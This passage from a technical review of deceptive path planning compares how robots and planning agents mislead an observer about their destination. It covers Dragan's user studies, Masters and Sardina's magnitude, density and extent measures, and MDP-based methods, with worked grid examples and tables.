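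The nine layouts each had two goals and differed in the distance to the goals, their spacing and whether one stood in front of the other. In 67 per cent of the drawings, the robot exaggerated its movement towards the decoy. Most of these paths went over the top of the decoy, and many circled it on the way, which some participants described as hovering. Another 14 per cent switched between the goals, about 5 per cent stayed ambiguous, and 7 per cent went directly to the decoy and then to the true goal. Dragan and colleagues link exaggeration with decoying, switching with dazzling, and ambiguity with masking, which are terms from Whaley's theory of deception.

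These percentages come from only about 54 drawings, and the six people often changed strategy between layouts to try something new. The animator was more consistent. In his main design, the robot moves sideways until it is in line with the decoy, heads for it, and turns towards the true goal just before reaching the decoy. Route C has much the same shape. He also drew an ambiguous path but judged it less deceptive, because the main design would make the observer believe in the wrong goal for longer and with more confidence, which are the two things the integral combines.

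### What viewers believed

Dragan and colleagues recruited people online to test whether such paths deceive anyone. Their second study compared four paths: a participant's hovering path, the animator's path, the program's exaggerated path and a straight line. All four took the same total time. Each of the 234 viewers saw only one video, so no one could learn from an earlier trick. The video stopped near the beginning, in the middle or near the end of the movement, and the viewer then named the goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

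Each of the deceptive paths misled significantly more people than the straight line. All three did very well at the middle point but differed at the others. Near the beginning, when the robot on the animator's path had just lined up with the decoy, some viewers thought it was heading for the correct goal because, they said, it seemed to be veering back. The corresponding moment on Route C is step 3, where the model observer's probability for the true goal is only 0.05. The layouts differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a sideways move convinces people less than the formula implies.

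Near the end, the program's path was the first to reveal the true goal, and 65 per cent of viewers named it correctly. This is probably due to the search method rather than the measure. The program spreads each local change over the whole path to keep it smooth, so it can't produce the sudden late turn that the animator drew. The hovering path was the most deceptive at this point. Dragan and colleagues had expected the three deceptive paths to be equally deceptive. Only the program's and the animator's came close, and a test for their equivalence just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

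The third study compared exaggeration, switching and ambiguity directly, using 313 viewers and videos stopped at six points. Exaggeration misled the most people, followed by ambiguity and then switching, and all the differences were significant. This result supports the measure better than the calculation does, because the viewers could have disagreed with the measure. The shapes of the curves matched too. The share of correct answers fell over time for exaggeration, went up and down for switching and stayed closer to one half for ambiguity.

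The sizes matched less well. Exaggeration and ambiguity misled more viewers than the formula predicted, and switching misled fewer. The result for switching may depend on where the videos stopped, but the viewers' comments suggest another explanation. Some judged by the robot's last movement. Others judged by the side where it had spent more time, which the model observer cannot do.

Ambiguous motion exposed a different weakness. When the robot moved straight up the middle, many viewers were unsure of its goal, as the formula predicts, but a surprisingly large number were very confident that it was "clearly" heading for one goal or the other. If half the viewers are certain of each goal, the error rate is the same as if everyone were guessing. The integral can't distinguish these cases, even though an observer who is guessing may wait while one who is certain will act.

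### A robot arm

A disc on a screen has few ways to move, so Dragan and colleagues repeated the test with a real seven-jointed robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. They showed 120 people a video of either the exaggerated reach or the predictable one, again stopped at one of three points. The exaggerated reach misled far more of them. Several explained their answer the way the model assumes, saying that the first movement would have been inefficient if the robot had been reaching for the other bottle. When the arm turned towards the true goal, some viewers kept their mistaken belief and explained the turn away, for instance as the robot only adjusting the angle of its hand. A few others guessed correctly from the beginning, but their arguments about how the arm worked were false.

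In a companion study, six people tried to deceive an observer while reaching for objects. Three exaggerated their reach towards the wrong object and changed direction just before they got there, much as the robot had. One first lined up a hand with the wrong object, and one used mainly the torso. The last moved to the wrong object in the ordinary way, reasoning that in a game an exaggerated reach would make an opponent suspicious. The formula assumes a naive observer, so it does not account for this kind of suspicion.

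Dragan and colleagues also had 12 people play a game against the robot arm, in which the player tried to steal the bottle the arm was about to grab. After one deceptive round, the players rated the robot as a better adversary and trusted it less. Five of the 12 thought the misleading movement was unintentional.

### Repeated play

The last study found that exaggeration stops working with repetition. With two goals, a viewer who realizes that the robot always points to the wrong one can choose the other. Fifty-one people watched six rounds each. In each round, the video stopped halfway, they guessed the goal, and then they watched the rest and learned whether they had been right. One group always saw exaggeration and another always saw ambiguity.

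For the remaining group, Dragan and colleagues treated the encounter as a game in which the robot either lies or tells the truth with its movement and the viewer either trusts or distrusts it. One side's gain is the other's loss, and the robot's best strategy is to lie at random half the time. They had the robot exaggerate its movement towards the decoy in the first round, when nobody would expect it, and follow the random strategy after that.

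In the first round, exaggeration deceived every viewer and ambiguity deceived about 40 per cent. By the sixth, ambiguity was significantly better than exaggeration at deceiving viewers. Over all six rounds the two did not differ significantly, and the mixed strategy produced more wrong answers than either. Part of the mixed strategy's advantage may be luck, because the random draw had the robot lying in four of the six rounds, and a viewer who always trusted it would have been wrong in those four.

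In the two honest rounds, the robot exaggerated its movements towards its *true* goal. Scored individually, those movements are about as undeceptive as possible, but they probably helped to keep viewers trusting the robot in the other four rounds. A measure that takes a single path and a fixed observer cannot capture this effect. In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2019) object that six fixed movements are too few to test repeated deception, and that a single guess at the midpoint is weak evidence when half of all guesses are right by chance. They used 20 rounds. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since studied an observer that learns, in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*.

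### Scoring Routes A, B and C

On the grid, time comes in steps, so the integral becomes a sum of the observer's belief in the true goal after each step. Dividing by the number of steps gives the mean belief. The table includes a padded version of Route C, in which the agent climbs to (−3,6), goes down to (−3,5) and back up ten times, and then heads right.

| Route | Steps | Sum of beliefs in the true goal | Sum of beliefs in the decoy | Mean belief in the true goal |
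|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.44 | 0.56 | 0.944 |
| B | 10 | 6.55 | 3.45 | 0.655 |
| C | 16 | 5.15 | 10.85 | 0.322 |
| C with ten round trips | 36 | 6.10 | 29.90 | 0.170 |

Without the padding, the order is exaggeration, then ambiguity, then the direct route, as the viewers' answers would suggest. Route B has the lowest mean of all 210 shortest paths, and no 16-step path has a lower mean than Route C. So for a given number of steps, the measure identifies sensible deceptive routes. The ambiguity objective gives a different order, as it should. The average gap between the two beliefs is 0.31 on Route B, 0.74 on Route C and 0.89 on Route A.

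The padding lowers Route C's mean from 0.322 to 0.170, because each of the 20 extra steps leaves the agent three columns to the left, where the belief in the true goal is 0.047. Enough round trips would bring the mean arbitrarily close to 0.047. But pacing up and down hides nothing new. The true goal still becomes the more probable one three steps before the agent arrives, so an observer who needs four steps to block it is as late as before.

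The padding doesn't have to take place near the decoy either. If the agent on Route A first makes ten round trips between (0,0) and (0,1), it adds 20 steps at a belief of 0.5, and its mean drops from 0.944 to 0.648. That is slightly lower than Route B's mean, even though the agent still reveals its goal just as quickly once it sets off.

The plain sum has the opposite fault. Every extra step adds to it, however slightly, so the ten round trips raise Route C's sum from 5.15 to 6.10 and make the route look less deceptive, even though the agent has only spent more time beside the decoy. After fifteen, Route C would rank as less deceptive than Route B. Summing the beliefs in the decoy instead would make Route C look more deceptive, since the ten round trips raise that sum from 10.85 to 29.90.

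### Why the total time has to stay fixed

All three of these faults disappear as ways of comparing paths if every path lasts equally long. With two goals and a total time T,

∫ P(decoy goal) dt = T − ∫ P(true goal) dt.

When T is the same for every path, lowering one integral raises the other by the same amount, so minimizing belief in the true goal is equivalent to maximizing belief in the decoy. When the agent can choose T, the two objectives can rank the same pair of routes in opposite orders, as they do for Route C with and without its padding. Dragan and colleagues don't discuss the requirement that T be fixed, but their program meets it because it represents each path by a fixed number of positions at equal time intervals and can't add more.

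A fixed time also justifies using the mean for the routes. If an agent must finish in time T and moves at constant speed, the integral is T multiplied by the mean belief. The agent on Route C then has to move 1.6 times as fast as the one on Route B, and the agent on the padded version 3.6 times as fast. If the penalty on motion is squared speed, the padded route's penalty would be about thirteen times Route B's. The observer's formula does not include this penalty, but a cap on it like the one Dragan and Srinivasa placed on legible motion would rule the route out.

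The original legibility score divides by a total, and so does a recent extension of it in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026). The paper plans paths for robots with friendly and hostile observers, and weights each moment by the time remaining, so early beliefs count most. On the grid, weighting each step by the number of steps left gives Route A 0.91, Route B 0.54 and Route C 0.15. Early weighting suits an observer who needs time to act, but it doesn't prevent padding. The ten round trips lower Route C's score to 0.08.

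Yammanuru and colleagues' observers may see only part of the map, so the scores count only the time the robot is in view. In one test the hostile observer watched a region in front of the goals. A path planned to suggest a decoy reduced the legibility score to 0.294, from 0.438 for the straight line, as intended. But it also scored lower than the straight line for belief in the decoy, 0.021 against 0.057, which they attribute to the straight line's longer stay in view. If the observer never sees the robot, they set every goal's probability to zero, which makes the legibility score zero. An observer who had seen nothing would still have a prior, so this zero is a convention rather than an estimate of belief.

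An agent with a fixed total time can still lower the observer's belief in the true goal by varying its speed. Suppose the agent on Route C must take exactly 16 units of time. If it follows the same path but covers the last seven steps at double speed, and spends the 3.5 units it saves waiting at (−3,6), the observer's average belief over time falls from 0.322 to 0.194. Several participants in the drawing study recommended this, because they wanted the robot to dart to its goal before an observer could realize what was happening. Others thought that fast movement looks purposeful and slow movement looks uncertain. If so, the change of speed would itself be evidence, which the model observer does not take into account.

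It is harder to decide whether waiting beside the decoy should count as deception. In this example the agent does benefit from waiting, because the observer has half as much time to react after the true goal becomes the more probable one. The hovering path in the second study also did unusually well with human viewers, and it used no more time than the others. So lingering can mislead people, and a measure should be able to reflect that. Ayub and colleagues have human viewers move a slider between two targets throughout the movement. Their error score averages the slider's distance from the true target over the whole time, so it automatically gives credit for lingering. But ten trips up and down the same square would make most people wonder what the agent was doing, and neither the mean nor the sum can show when they start to wonder.

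## Deceptive paths: how strongly, how often and how far

In 2017, Masters and Sardina proposed measuring the extent of a deception, which is how far the agent gets before the deception ends. They wanted to rank the convoy's possible routes without rewarding mere delay, since an agent that paces up and down beside a decoy makes its journey longer but gets no closer to its true goal. Most of their paper is about extent, but they also defined a deception's magnitude, which is how strongly a single step misleads the observer, and its density, which depends on how many steps point to the true goal.

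### Truthful and deceptive steps

Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if, after it, the observer thinks the true goal is strictly more probable than every other goal. Any other step is deceptive, including one that leaves the true goal tied with a decoy. Route B therefore has six deceptive steps followed by four truthful ones. All ten steps of Route A are truthful, and its only deceptive position is the start, where the goals are equally likely.

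Only the order of the goals matters here, so an analyst can classify every position on a map by comparing cost differences, without calculating probabilities. But a truthful step may still leave the observer very uncertain. Suppose there are five possible destinations, and the observer gives the true one a probability of 0.21 and each of the others 0.1975. The step is truthful, but an observer who bet on the most probable destination would expect to lose 79 per cent of the time.

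If all the goals are equally likely at first, every path starts at a deceptive position. It also ends at a truthful one, given the extra observation in which the agent stays where it is. So every path has a last deceptive point, after which every step is truthful. A path is strongly deceptive if every position up to that point is deceptive, and weakly deceptive if some of them are truthful. These labels don't depend on where the point lies. Route A's last deceptive point is its start, so it counts as strongly deceptive even though the observer favours the right goal from the first step.

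### Magnitude

Masters and Sardina give one formula for showing the false and another for hiding the true. At any step,

simulation = (probability of the most probable decoy) − (probability of the true goal).

The result lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when a decoy is more probable than the true goal. It reaches 0.91 at step 3 of Route C and never rises above 0 on Route B. With more than two goals, one strong decoy gives a higher result than two decoys that split the same total probability, whereas the integral for robot motion gives both cases the same score.

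For dissimulation they use Shannon's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. They print it as

dissimulation = sum over all goals of P(goal) × log₂ P(goal),

which lacks the minus sign that entropy has in front of the sum. With the minus sign, an observer torn equally between two goals has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain observer has an entropy of 0. Without it, the first six steps of Route B score −1, and the score rises towards 0 as the observer becomes more certain. Since they name Shannon's entropy and describe the quantity as "the degree of ambiguity", this is clearly a slip. But a program that maximized the printed formula would look for paths that leave the observer as certain as possible.

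Even with the right sign, entropy does not depend on which goal the observer favours. After three steps the entropy is 0.28 bits on both Route A and Route C, although the observer is nearly sure of the true goal on Route A and nearly sure of the decoy on Route C. High entropy is therefore evidence of ambiguity, but low entropy could mean that the deception has completely succeeded or completely failed, and the simulation formula is needed to tell which. Masters and Sardina also give no rule for combining the magnitudes of separate steps into one figure for a path.

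### Density

Every truthful step gives the observer an opportunity to identify the goal, so density falls as these steps accumulate:

density = 1 / (number of truthful steps).

Route A has a density of 1/10. Routes B and C each have four truthful steps and a density of 1/4, although six of Route B's ten steps are deceptive, compared with twelve of Route C's sixteen. Their densities match because the formula ignores deceptive steps, so density is not a proportion, despite its name. Ten round trips beside the decoy would still leave Route C's density at 1/4.

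The number of truthful steps depends on how the map divides the journey. If every step on the grid became two half-steps, Route B's density would drop to 1/8, although the agent would travel the same line and the observer would hold the same beliefs at each place. Uneven divisions can reverse a ranking. If the map shows the column leading up to the true goal as a single stretch of road but divides the top row into tenths of a unit, Route A has 5 truthful steps and Route B has 40, so Route A ranks as more deceptive. Measuring the distance the agent covers in truthful territory would avoid this problem, because that distance is 10 for Route A and 4 for Routes B and C, however finely the map divides them.

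### Extent and path completion

For the paper's main measure, Masters and Sardina needed to measure how late the last deceptive point comes. They give an example to show that counting steps can mislead. The point comes at step 312 on a long path, with 200 truthful steps left, and at step 203 on a shorter path, with only 10 left. The long path stays deceptive for more steps, but the agent on the shorter path is much nearer its goal when the observer finally favours that goal. An agent could also postpone the point forever by looping, which is the same problem that made a budget necessary for worst-case distinctiveness.

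Masters and Sardina measure the agent's progress instead. For an agent at position n,

path completion = (cheapest cost from the start to the true goal) − (cheapest cost from n to the true goal).

This is the true goal's cost difference with the sign reversed. Masters and Sardina compare it to task completion in a project plan, which depends on how much work is left, regardless of effort already wasted. A path's extent is its path completion at the last deceptive point. For Route A that point is the start, so the extent is 0. For Routes B and C the last deceptive point is (0,6), which is 4 steps from the true goal, so the extent is 10 − 4 = 6. The extent is not changed by the round trips beside the decoy or by round trips between (0,0) and (0,1) before Route A. They describe this as the difference between "deceiving longer" and "deceiving further".

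Liu and colleagues instead measure extent as the shortest distance from the last deceptive point to the goal, so a lower number means more deception. Route A scores 10, and Routes B and C score 4. This distance indicates how much warning the observer gets. An observing assassin who needs longer than that to reach the destination will arrive too late, provided that the assassin waits until the true goal looks most likely and the agent then goes straight to it. If the agent wanders after its last deceptive point, the observer gets more warning than the extent implies.

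### The radius within which no step can deceive

An agent can't keep up the deception all the way to its goal on most maps, and Masters and Sardina worked out where it has to stop. Let a be the cheapest cost from the start to the true goal, b the cheapest cost from the start to the decoy, and c the cheapest cost from one goal to the other. (Here b is a distance, not the constant in the observer's formula.) Suppose the agent is on a shortest path between the two goals, at a distance β from the true one and so c − β from the decoy. The observer finds the goals equally likely if their cost differences are equal:

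β − a = (c − β) − b,

which gives

β = (c + a − b)/2.

No position closer than β to the true goal can be deceptive. If a position is at distance d from the true goal, it must be at least c − d from the decoy, because going from one goal to the other through that position can't cost less than c. The decoy's cost difference is then at least c − d − b, while the true goal's is d − a. The true goal's is strictly smaller, and the position therefore truthful, whenever 2d is less than c + a − b, which means whenever d is less than β. The last deceptive point of any path must therefore be at least β from the true goal, and no path can have an extent greater than a − β. If there are several decoys, the analyst calculates β for each and uses the smallest.

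On the grid, a and b are both 10 and c is 8, so the radius is 4 and the greatest possible extent is 6. Routes B and C both reach this maximum.

The limit a − β can also be written as (a + b − c)/2. On a road network whose branches never rejoin, this is the distance the agent would travel towards either goal before reaching the fork. The limit therefore depends heavily on where the decoy lies. If the decoy is directly beyond the true goal, the radius is zero and the agent reveals nothing until it stops. If the decoy is on the way to the true goal, the radius is the distance between them, so the deception ends as soon as the agent passes the decoy.

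The proof relies on distances being the same in both directions, but Masters and Sardina's definition of a map allows one-way roads, and on those the formula can fail. For example, suppose a junction is one kilometre from each of two goals, on the only road from the start to either, and the shortest route from the true goal to the decoy is a 100-kilometre loop. Then a equals b, c is 100, and the formula gives a radius of 50 kilometres, but the goals are tied at the junction, only one kilometre from the true goal.

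Where no position lies at exactly the distance β, the formula gives a lower limit, and the real radius is somewhat larger. A planner can still use it to decide roughly where to send the agent first, without calculating any probabilities. Masters and Sardina look for a deceptive position about β from the true goal and call it the target. According to Liu and colleagues, deception no longer has any value inside the radius, and the agent should go straight to its goal.

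### Where the three scores disagree

The following table adds a path that goes 1 step right, 6 up, 1 left and then 4 right. Because Masters and Sardina don't say how to combine magnitudes, the last two columns average them over the steps, using entropy with the correct sign.

| Path | Extent | Density | Mean simulation | Mean entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0 | 1/10 | −0.89 | 0.26 |
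| Route B | 6 | 1/4 | −0.31 | 0.78 |
| Route C | 6 | 1/4 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 1 right, 6 up, 1 left, 4 right | 6 | 1/11 | −0.53 | 0.72 |

Routes B and C have the same extent and density, although Route B leaves the observer undecided and Route C leaves the observer convinced of something false. Only magnitude distinguishes them. Route C scores higher on simulation and Route B on entropy, so their ranking depends on which kind of magnitude the analyst prefers.

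On the added path, the observer favours the true goal for the first seven steps. Then the agent steps back to (0,6), where the goals are tied, and from there it heads for the true goal. That single tie gives the path the greatest possible extent, but its density is lower than Route A's. An observer who acted as soon as they favoured one goal would go to the true goal after the first step, so extent alone is a poor measure of deceptiveness when the observer might act early.

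For Routes A, B and C, density gives no information beyond extent. Each route is strongly deceptive and goes directly to the true goal after its last deceptive point, so the number of truthful steps equals the distance left at that point, which is 10 minus the extent. Density adds information only if the agent takes truthful steps before the last deceptive point or wanders after it.

Route B's high scores depend entirely on counting ties as deceptive. If the observer starts with a belief of 0.51 in the true goal instead of 0.5, that belief stays at 0.51 for the first six steps of Route B, so every step is truthful and there is no last deceptive point. Route C loses only one unit of extent under the same change. Masters and Sardina assume that all goals are equally likely at the start, so this case is outside their definitions, but few agents will know an observer's initial beliefs that precisely.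 An agent on the grid could protect itself by climbing one column further left, which adds two steps and keeps the observer's belief in the true goal at 0.27 on the way up.

The agent can instead climb one column to the right without lengthening its path. The extent is then 0, as on Route A, but the observer's belief in the true goal stays at 0.73 until the agent reaches the top row, whereas on Route A it reaches 0.98 after four steps. For an observer who reacts less to detours, with a constant of 0.1 in the formula, the belief would be 0.55 all the way up, hardly more informed than at the start. The extent would still be 0, because it depends only on which goal the observer considers most likely.

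### The experiment with 50 problems

Masters and Sardina tested four ways of producing deceptive paths on 50 problems from two game maps, with three extra candidate goals added at random locations. The simplest was to take a shortest path to the decoy with the smallest β and then go to the true goal. The other three methods led the agent to the target and then to the true goal. One took any shortest path to the target. Another adjusted the search to discourage positions nearer to the true goal than to the decoy. The last, which they call pruning, removed every truthful position from the part of the search before the target.

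They cut each path off at the radius, beyond which every step is truthful, and checked whether it was deceptive at six earlier stages. The table gives the percentage of paths still deceptive at each stage and the average cost of the complete path.

| Path | Cost | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the true goal | 215.9 | 78 | 68 | 40 | 32 | 22 | 12 |
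| Via the decoy | 375.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Via the target | 245.2 | 92 | 88 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 74 |
| Via the target, favouring the decoy | 245.6 | 90 | 90 | 72 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Via the target, truthful positions pruned | 248.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The two rows of 100 per cent follow from the definitions. Pruning removes every truthful position by design. On a shortest path to the decoy, each unit of travel lowers the decoy's cost difference by a full unit, and no other goal's can fall faster, so the true goal can at best tie. On the way back, the decoy's cost difference stays lower than the true goal's until the tipping point.

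The differences in path length and computing time, on the other hand, are real findings. A path via the decoy was on average 74 per cent longer than the shortest path, but a pruned path was only 15 per cent longer and was just as deceptive by these measures. Masters and Sardina conclude that a fully deceptive path can also be fully rational, without the loops and detours that people expect. Route B is an extreme case, because it is itself a shortest path. Pruning took about 700 times as long to compute as going via the target without pruning, but they attribute this to working out each position's probabilities during the search, which a planner could do in advance.

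Favouring the decoy made little difference to either path cost or deception. With both unpruned methods, more paths were deceptive at the 99 per cent stage than at the 90 per cent stage, so on some of them the observer must have favoured the true goal for a while and then stopped. The same happens on the added path on the grid.

The agents that took the shortest paths weren't trying to deceive anyone, but 40 per cent of those paths were deceptive at the halfway point. A high score early in a journey is therefore weak evidence of an intention to mislead, at least on maps like these.

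No people took part in the experiment. Masters and Sardina expected that a person, unlike the model observer, would stop believing in the decoy once the agent walked past it. They thought the plain path via the target might deceive a person for longer, even though the path via the decoy has the better density.

### Planning by magnitude

Two papers in the journal *Entropy* took up magnitude in January 2020. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning*, argued that the last deceptive point was too narrow a basis for planning. It uses only the true goal and one decoy, and it gives an agent with time or fuel to spare no way of using them. Their own method assigns a magnitude to every position and finds the path with the highest total of

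(1 + magnitude at the end of the segment) × length of the segment,

without exceeding a limit on the path's length. They solve this as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some quantities have to be whole numbers. Here each segment of the map gets a 1 if the path uses it and a 0 if it doesn't. The agent can loop, but it can't travel the same segment in the same direction twice, which rules out repeated pacing beside the decoy.

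The magnitude can be simulation, dissimulation or a weighted sum of the two. With simulation and only two goals, 1 + magnitude is twice the observer's belief in the decoy. A path's total on the grid is therefore twice the sum of those beliefs, which gives 1.1 for Route A, 6.9 for Route B and 21.7 for Route C. The total tends to favour long paths because simulation can't fall below −1, so an extra segment never lowers it. This gives the planner an incentive to use its full allowance. Xu and colleagues treat the resulting loops as an advantage for agents with plenty of time, but the totals aren't a fair way to compare paths of different lengths.

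They also repeat the dissimulation formula without its minus sign. As printed, the formula gives Route A a total of 7.4 and Route B 2.2, so a planner maximizing it would choose the path that reveals the goal at once. Their software probably had the sign right, because in their worked example the dissimulation path loops near the start, where the observer is least certain.

Xu and colleagues compared their paths with the 2017 methods using a recognition program's F-measure, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that is lower when a path is more deceptive. Of the 2017 methods, pruning did best overall. Simulation did about as well as pruning when there were three to five goals, and better when there were two. Dissimulation beat pruning only when there were more than three goals, which makes sense because an observer who is unsure between many goals has more ways to be wrong. An equal mixture of simulation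 and dissimulation beat pruning for every number of goals they tried.

Their recognition program relied more on the agent's history than Masters and Sardina's observer does, and this changed the result for the path via the decoy. That path was the most deceptive in the first half of the journey, but its deceptiveness then fell faster than any other path's, because the program revised its prediction when the agent walked past the decoy. Masters and Sardina had expected a person to react this way. Extent and density would not have reflected this change at all, since both are based on an observer that considers only the agent's position.

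It is still unclear how to weight the two kinds of magnitude, even though the equal mixture succeeded. With the averages for the grid, Route C ranks above Route B only if simulation has a weight of more than about 0.32. The same weights also favour ambiguity more as the number of goals grows, because entropy can reach 1 bit with two goals and 2.3 bits with five, while simulation never exceeds 1.

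Maximizing the total also allows truthful steps if the rest of the path makes up for them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs*, checked 50 problems on larger maps at several stages before the last deceptive point. At the 99 per cent stage, 86 per cent of the simulation paths, 92 per cent of the mixed paths and 56 per cent of the dissimulation paths were deceptive. Pruning guarantees 100 per cent, so it is still the better choice when even a brief truthful step is unacceptable.

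That paper was mainly about speed. Xu and colleagues planned a rough path on a shrunken map and used it to guide the search on the full one. Shrinking the map eightfold cut the time to find a simulation path from 43 seconds to 8, but the share of paths still deceptive at the 99 per cent stage fell from 86 to 52 per cent. The lost detail evidently matters most near the end, where a small change of position can make the true goal look the most likely.

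### The missing single index

In 2017 Masters and Sardina planned to combine magnitude, density and extent into one index to make paths easier to compare, but they left this for future work. Multiplying the three wouldn't work because extent is a distance, density depends on how the map divides a journey, and magnitude may be a difference in probability or a number of bits. The product would also count the same success twice when density repeats the information in extent, as it does for Routes A, B and C.

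Later researchers have used single scores, but the scores closest to this work don't combine the three measures. *Deceptive Path Planning via Count-Based Reinforcement Learning under Specific Time Constraint* (2024) subtracts the probability of the true goal from 1 at every position between the start and the goal, then averages the results. On the grid this gives 0.06 for Route A, 0.38 for Route B and 0.72 for Route C. The score is 1 minus the mean belief from the work on robot motion, except that it leaves out the final step. Agents can raise it by lingering, which the paper deliberately allows, so it compares only paths with the same time limit.

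In its tests on 100 small maps with one decoy each, agents that learned by trial and error to maximize this average scored 12.53 per cent higher than the 2017 methods. The tests used the same score the agents had trained on, while the older methods were designed for a different one. The result is therefore better evidence that the training worked than that the new paths would fool more people.

Price, Masters and colleagues later divided a plan's deceptive quantity by its cost. Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026), in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, still credit Masters and Sardina with formalizing the problem and defining the last deceptive point, but report that researchers use various metrics to measure how far an agent departs from the behaviour an observer expects.

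## Deception under uncertainty: a cost for every state the agent visits

A driver in traffic or a drone in gusty wind can choose an action but can't control exactly where it will lead. In 2021, Yagiz Savas, Christos Verginis and Ufuk Topcu extended deceptive route planning to such cases in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (conference version 2022). They give each state a cost based on what the observer would believe if the agent were there, then look for the way of acting with the lowest expected total cost.

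They model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. A policy selects the agent's action in each state, possibly at random, so one policy can lead to many paths.

### What the observer expects

Savas and colleagues assume that the observer has a policy in mind for each goal. It is the policy that reaches the goal with the highest possible probability and, subject to that, minimizes the expected total of

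cost of the action − α × entropy of the choice.

The entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices among the actions in a state, so the number α, called the efficiency parameter, sets how much randomness the observer expects. The name is misleading because the observer expects less efficiency when α is higher. When α is near zero, the observer expects the agent to take only lowest-cost paths.

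To find the expected policy, a program calculates a value V for each state s and goal G:

V_G(s) = α × log of the sum over actions a of exp(Q_G(s, a)/α).

Here Q_G(s, a) is the average value of the next state, discounted slightly, minus the cost of the action. When α is small, the best action dominates the sum and V_G(s) is roughly the cheapest cost to the goal with a minus sign. When α is larger, a state also gains value from having many reasonable routes to the goal. The observer's belief follows from Bayes' rule:

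P(G | s) is proportional to P(G) × exp[(V_G(s) − V_G(start))/α].

The published formula omits the division by α, which is correct only if the costs have already been divided by α. For small α, the exponent is the negative of the cost difference divided by α, so this observer is the same as the one in the grid example, with b = 1/α.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and used it to learn what taxi drivers care about when they choose a route. They fitted it to trips by 25 drivers in Pittsburgh and tested it on 7,403 other trips. The model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the one the driver took, and the fastest route shared 72 per cent. They also used the model to infer a driver's destination from the beginning of a trip. These results are good evidence that the model describes how people drive,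 but a deceiver needs to know what people infer from watching someone else, which the taxi data don't show.

Random outcomes complicate the inference. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding the randomness of whole paths would make the expected agent favour actions with unpredictable results. Savas and colleagues avoid this problem in their definition of the expected policy by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices. For the observer's belief, however, they use a 2008 approximation that works when chance has little effect on behaviour.

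Suppose an agent on the grid tries to go up from (0,0), but a gust carries it left to (−1,0). The approximation lowers the observer's belief in the true goal from 0.5 to 0.27, as if the agent had chosen to go left. An observer who saw the attempt and knew about the wind would reach the same belief with or without the gust, because the wind does not depend on the agent's goal. The approximate observer can therefore mistake bad luck for a deliberate change of direction, and the score then counts this as deception.

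### Two costs

For exaggeration, the cost of a state is

1 + P(true goal) − P(most probable decoy).

The cost of a state ranges from 0, when the observer is certain of one decoy, to 2, when the observer is certain of the true goal. It equals 1 minus Masters and Sardina's measure of simulation. Goal states have zero cost, and the run ends when the agent reaches any goal.

With two goals, the decoy's probability is 1 − P(true goal), so the cost simplifies to 2 × P(true goal). The total is then twice the sum of beliefs that Dragan and colleagues' objective gives on the grid, apart from differences in how the first and last positions are treated. With more goals, the two measures differ, just as simulation differs from Dragan and colleagues' integral.

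The cost for ambiguity is the sum of |P(G) − P(G′)| over all pairs of goals. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, so with two goals the cost is twice the gap between the two beliefs. The table gives the totals for the three routes, using the shared observer with b = 0.5 as an approximation.

| Route | Total exaggeration cost | Total ambiguity cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17.9 | 15.8 |
| B | 12.1 | 4.3 |
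| C | 9.3 | 21.8 |

A lower total means more deception of the type being measured. Route C is the best of the three at exaggeration. It is the worst at ambiguity because an observer who is sure of the decoy is as far from undecided as one who is sure of the truth.

Neither cost can be negative, so visiting an extra state never lowers the total, and minimizing the total doesn't reward a planner for lingering beside the decoy. But the total, like the plain sum of beliefs, is a poor way to compare finished routes of different lengths.

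In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024) turned the exaggeration cost into a reward so that an agent could learn by trial and error. Because an agent could collect this reward repeatedly by walking in circles, they gave it only on the first visit to each state and cancelled it if the agent missed a deadline.

Fatemi and colleagues also had trouble training agents with the ambiguity cost. It penalized the areas around the goals but changed little farther away, so it gave an agent far from every goal almost no guidance. They think the cause is probably how the observer model calculates values. The shared observer doesn't have this weakness, since a step to the right from (0,0) changes its belief exactly as much as one from (0,6). Their replacement rewards the agent for being about equally far from the true goal and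 each decoy, without using the observer's beliefs.

### Finding the policy with the lowest total

A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to constraints on other weighted sums of them. Savas and colleagues use one unknown for each state and action, the expected number of times the agent will take that action in that state. Multiplying each unknown by the cost of its state and adding the results gives the expected total cost. One set of constraints ensures that the agent leaves each state as often as it enters it, counting its start as an entry. Another requires the agent to reach the true goal with the highest possible probability. The policy then chooses each action with a probability equal to the action's expected count divided by the total for its state.

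The solution is a global optimum, whereas Dragan and colleagues' local search can stop at a path that is better only than its neighbours. This difference matters most where obstacles separate the good paths.

The solution may still include wasted movement. On the grid, every position in the middle column has an ambiguity cost of zero, so an agent could move up and down it forever without changing its total. Savas and colleagues therefore solve a second linear program, which keeps the total at its minimum and finds the policy with the fewest expected steps. For ambiguity on the grid, the result is Route B. For exaggeration, the resulting route is slightly longer than Route C, with 18 steps and a total of 9.2. The agent goes one column further left and climbs to just below the decoy before turning back.

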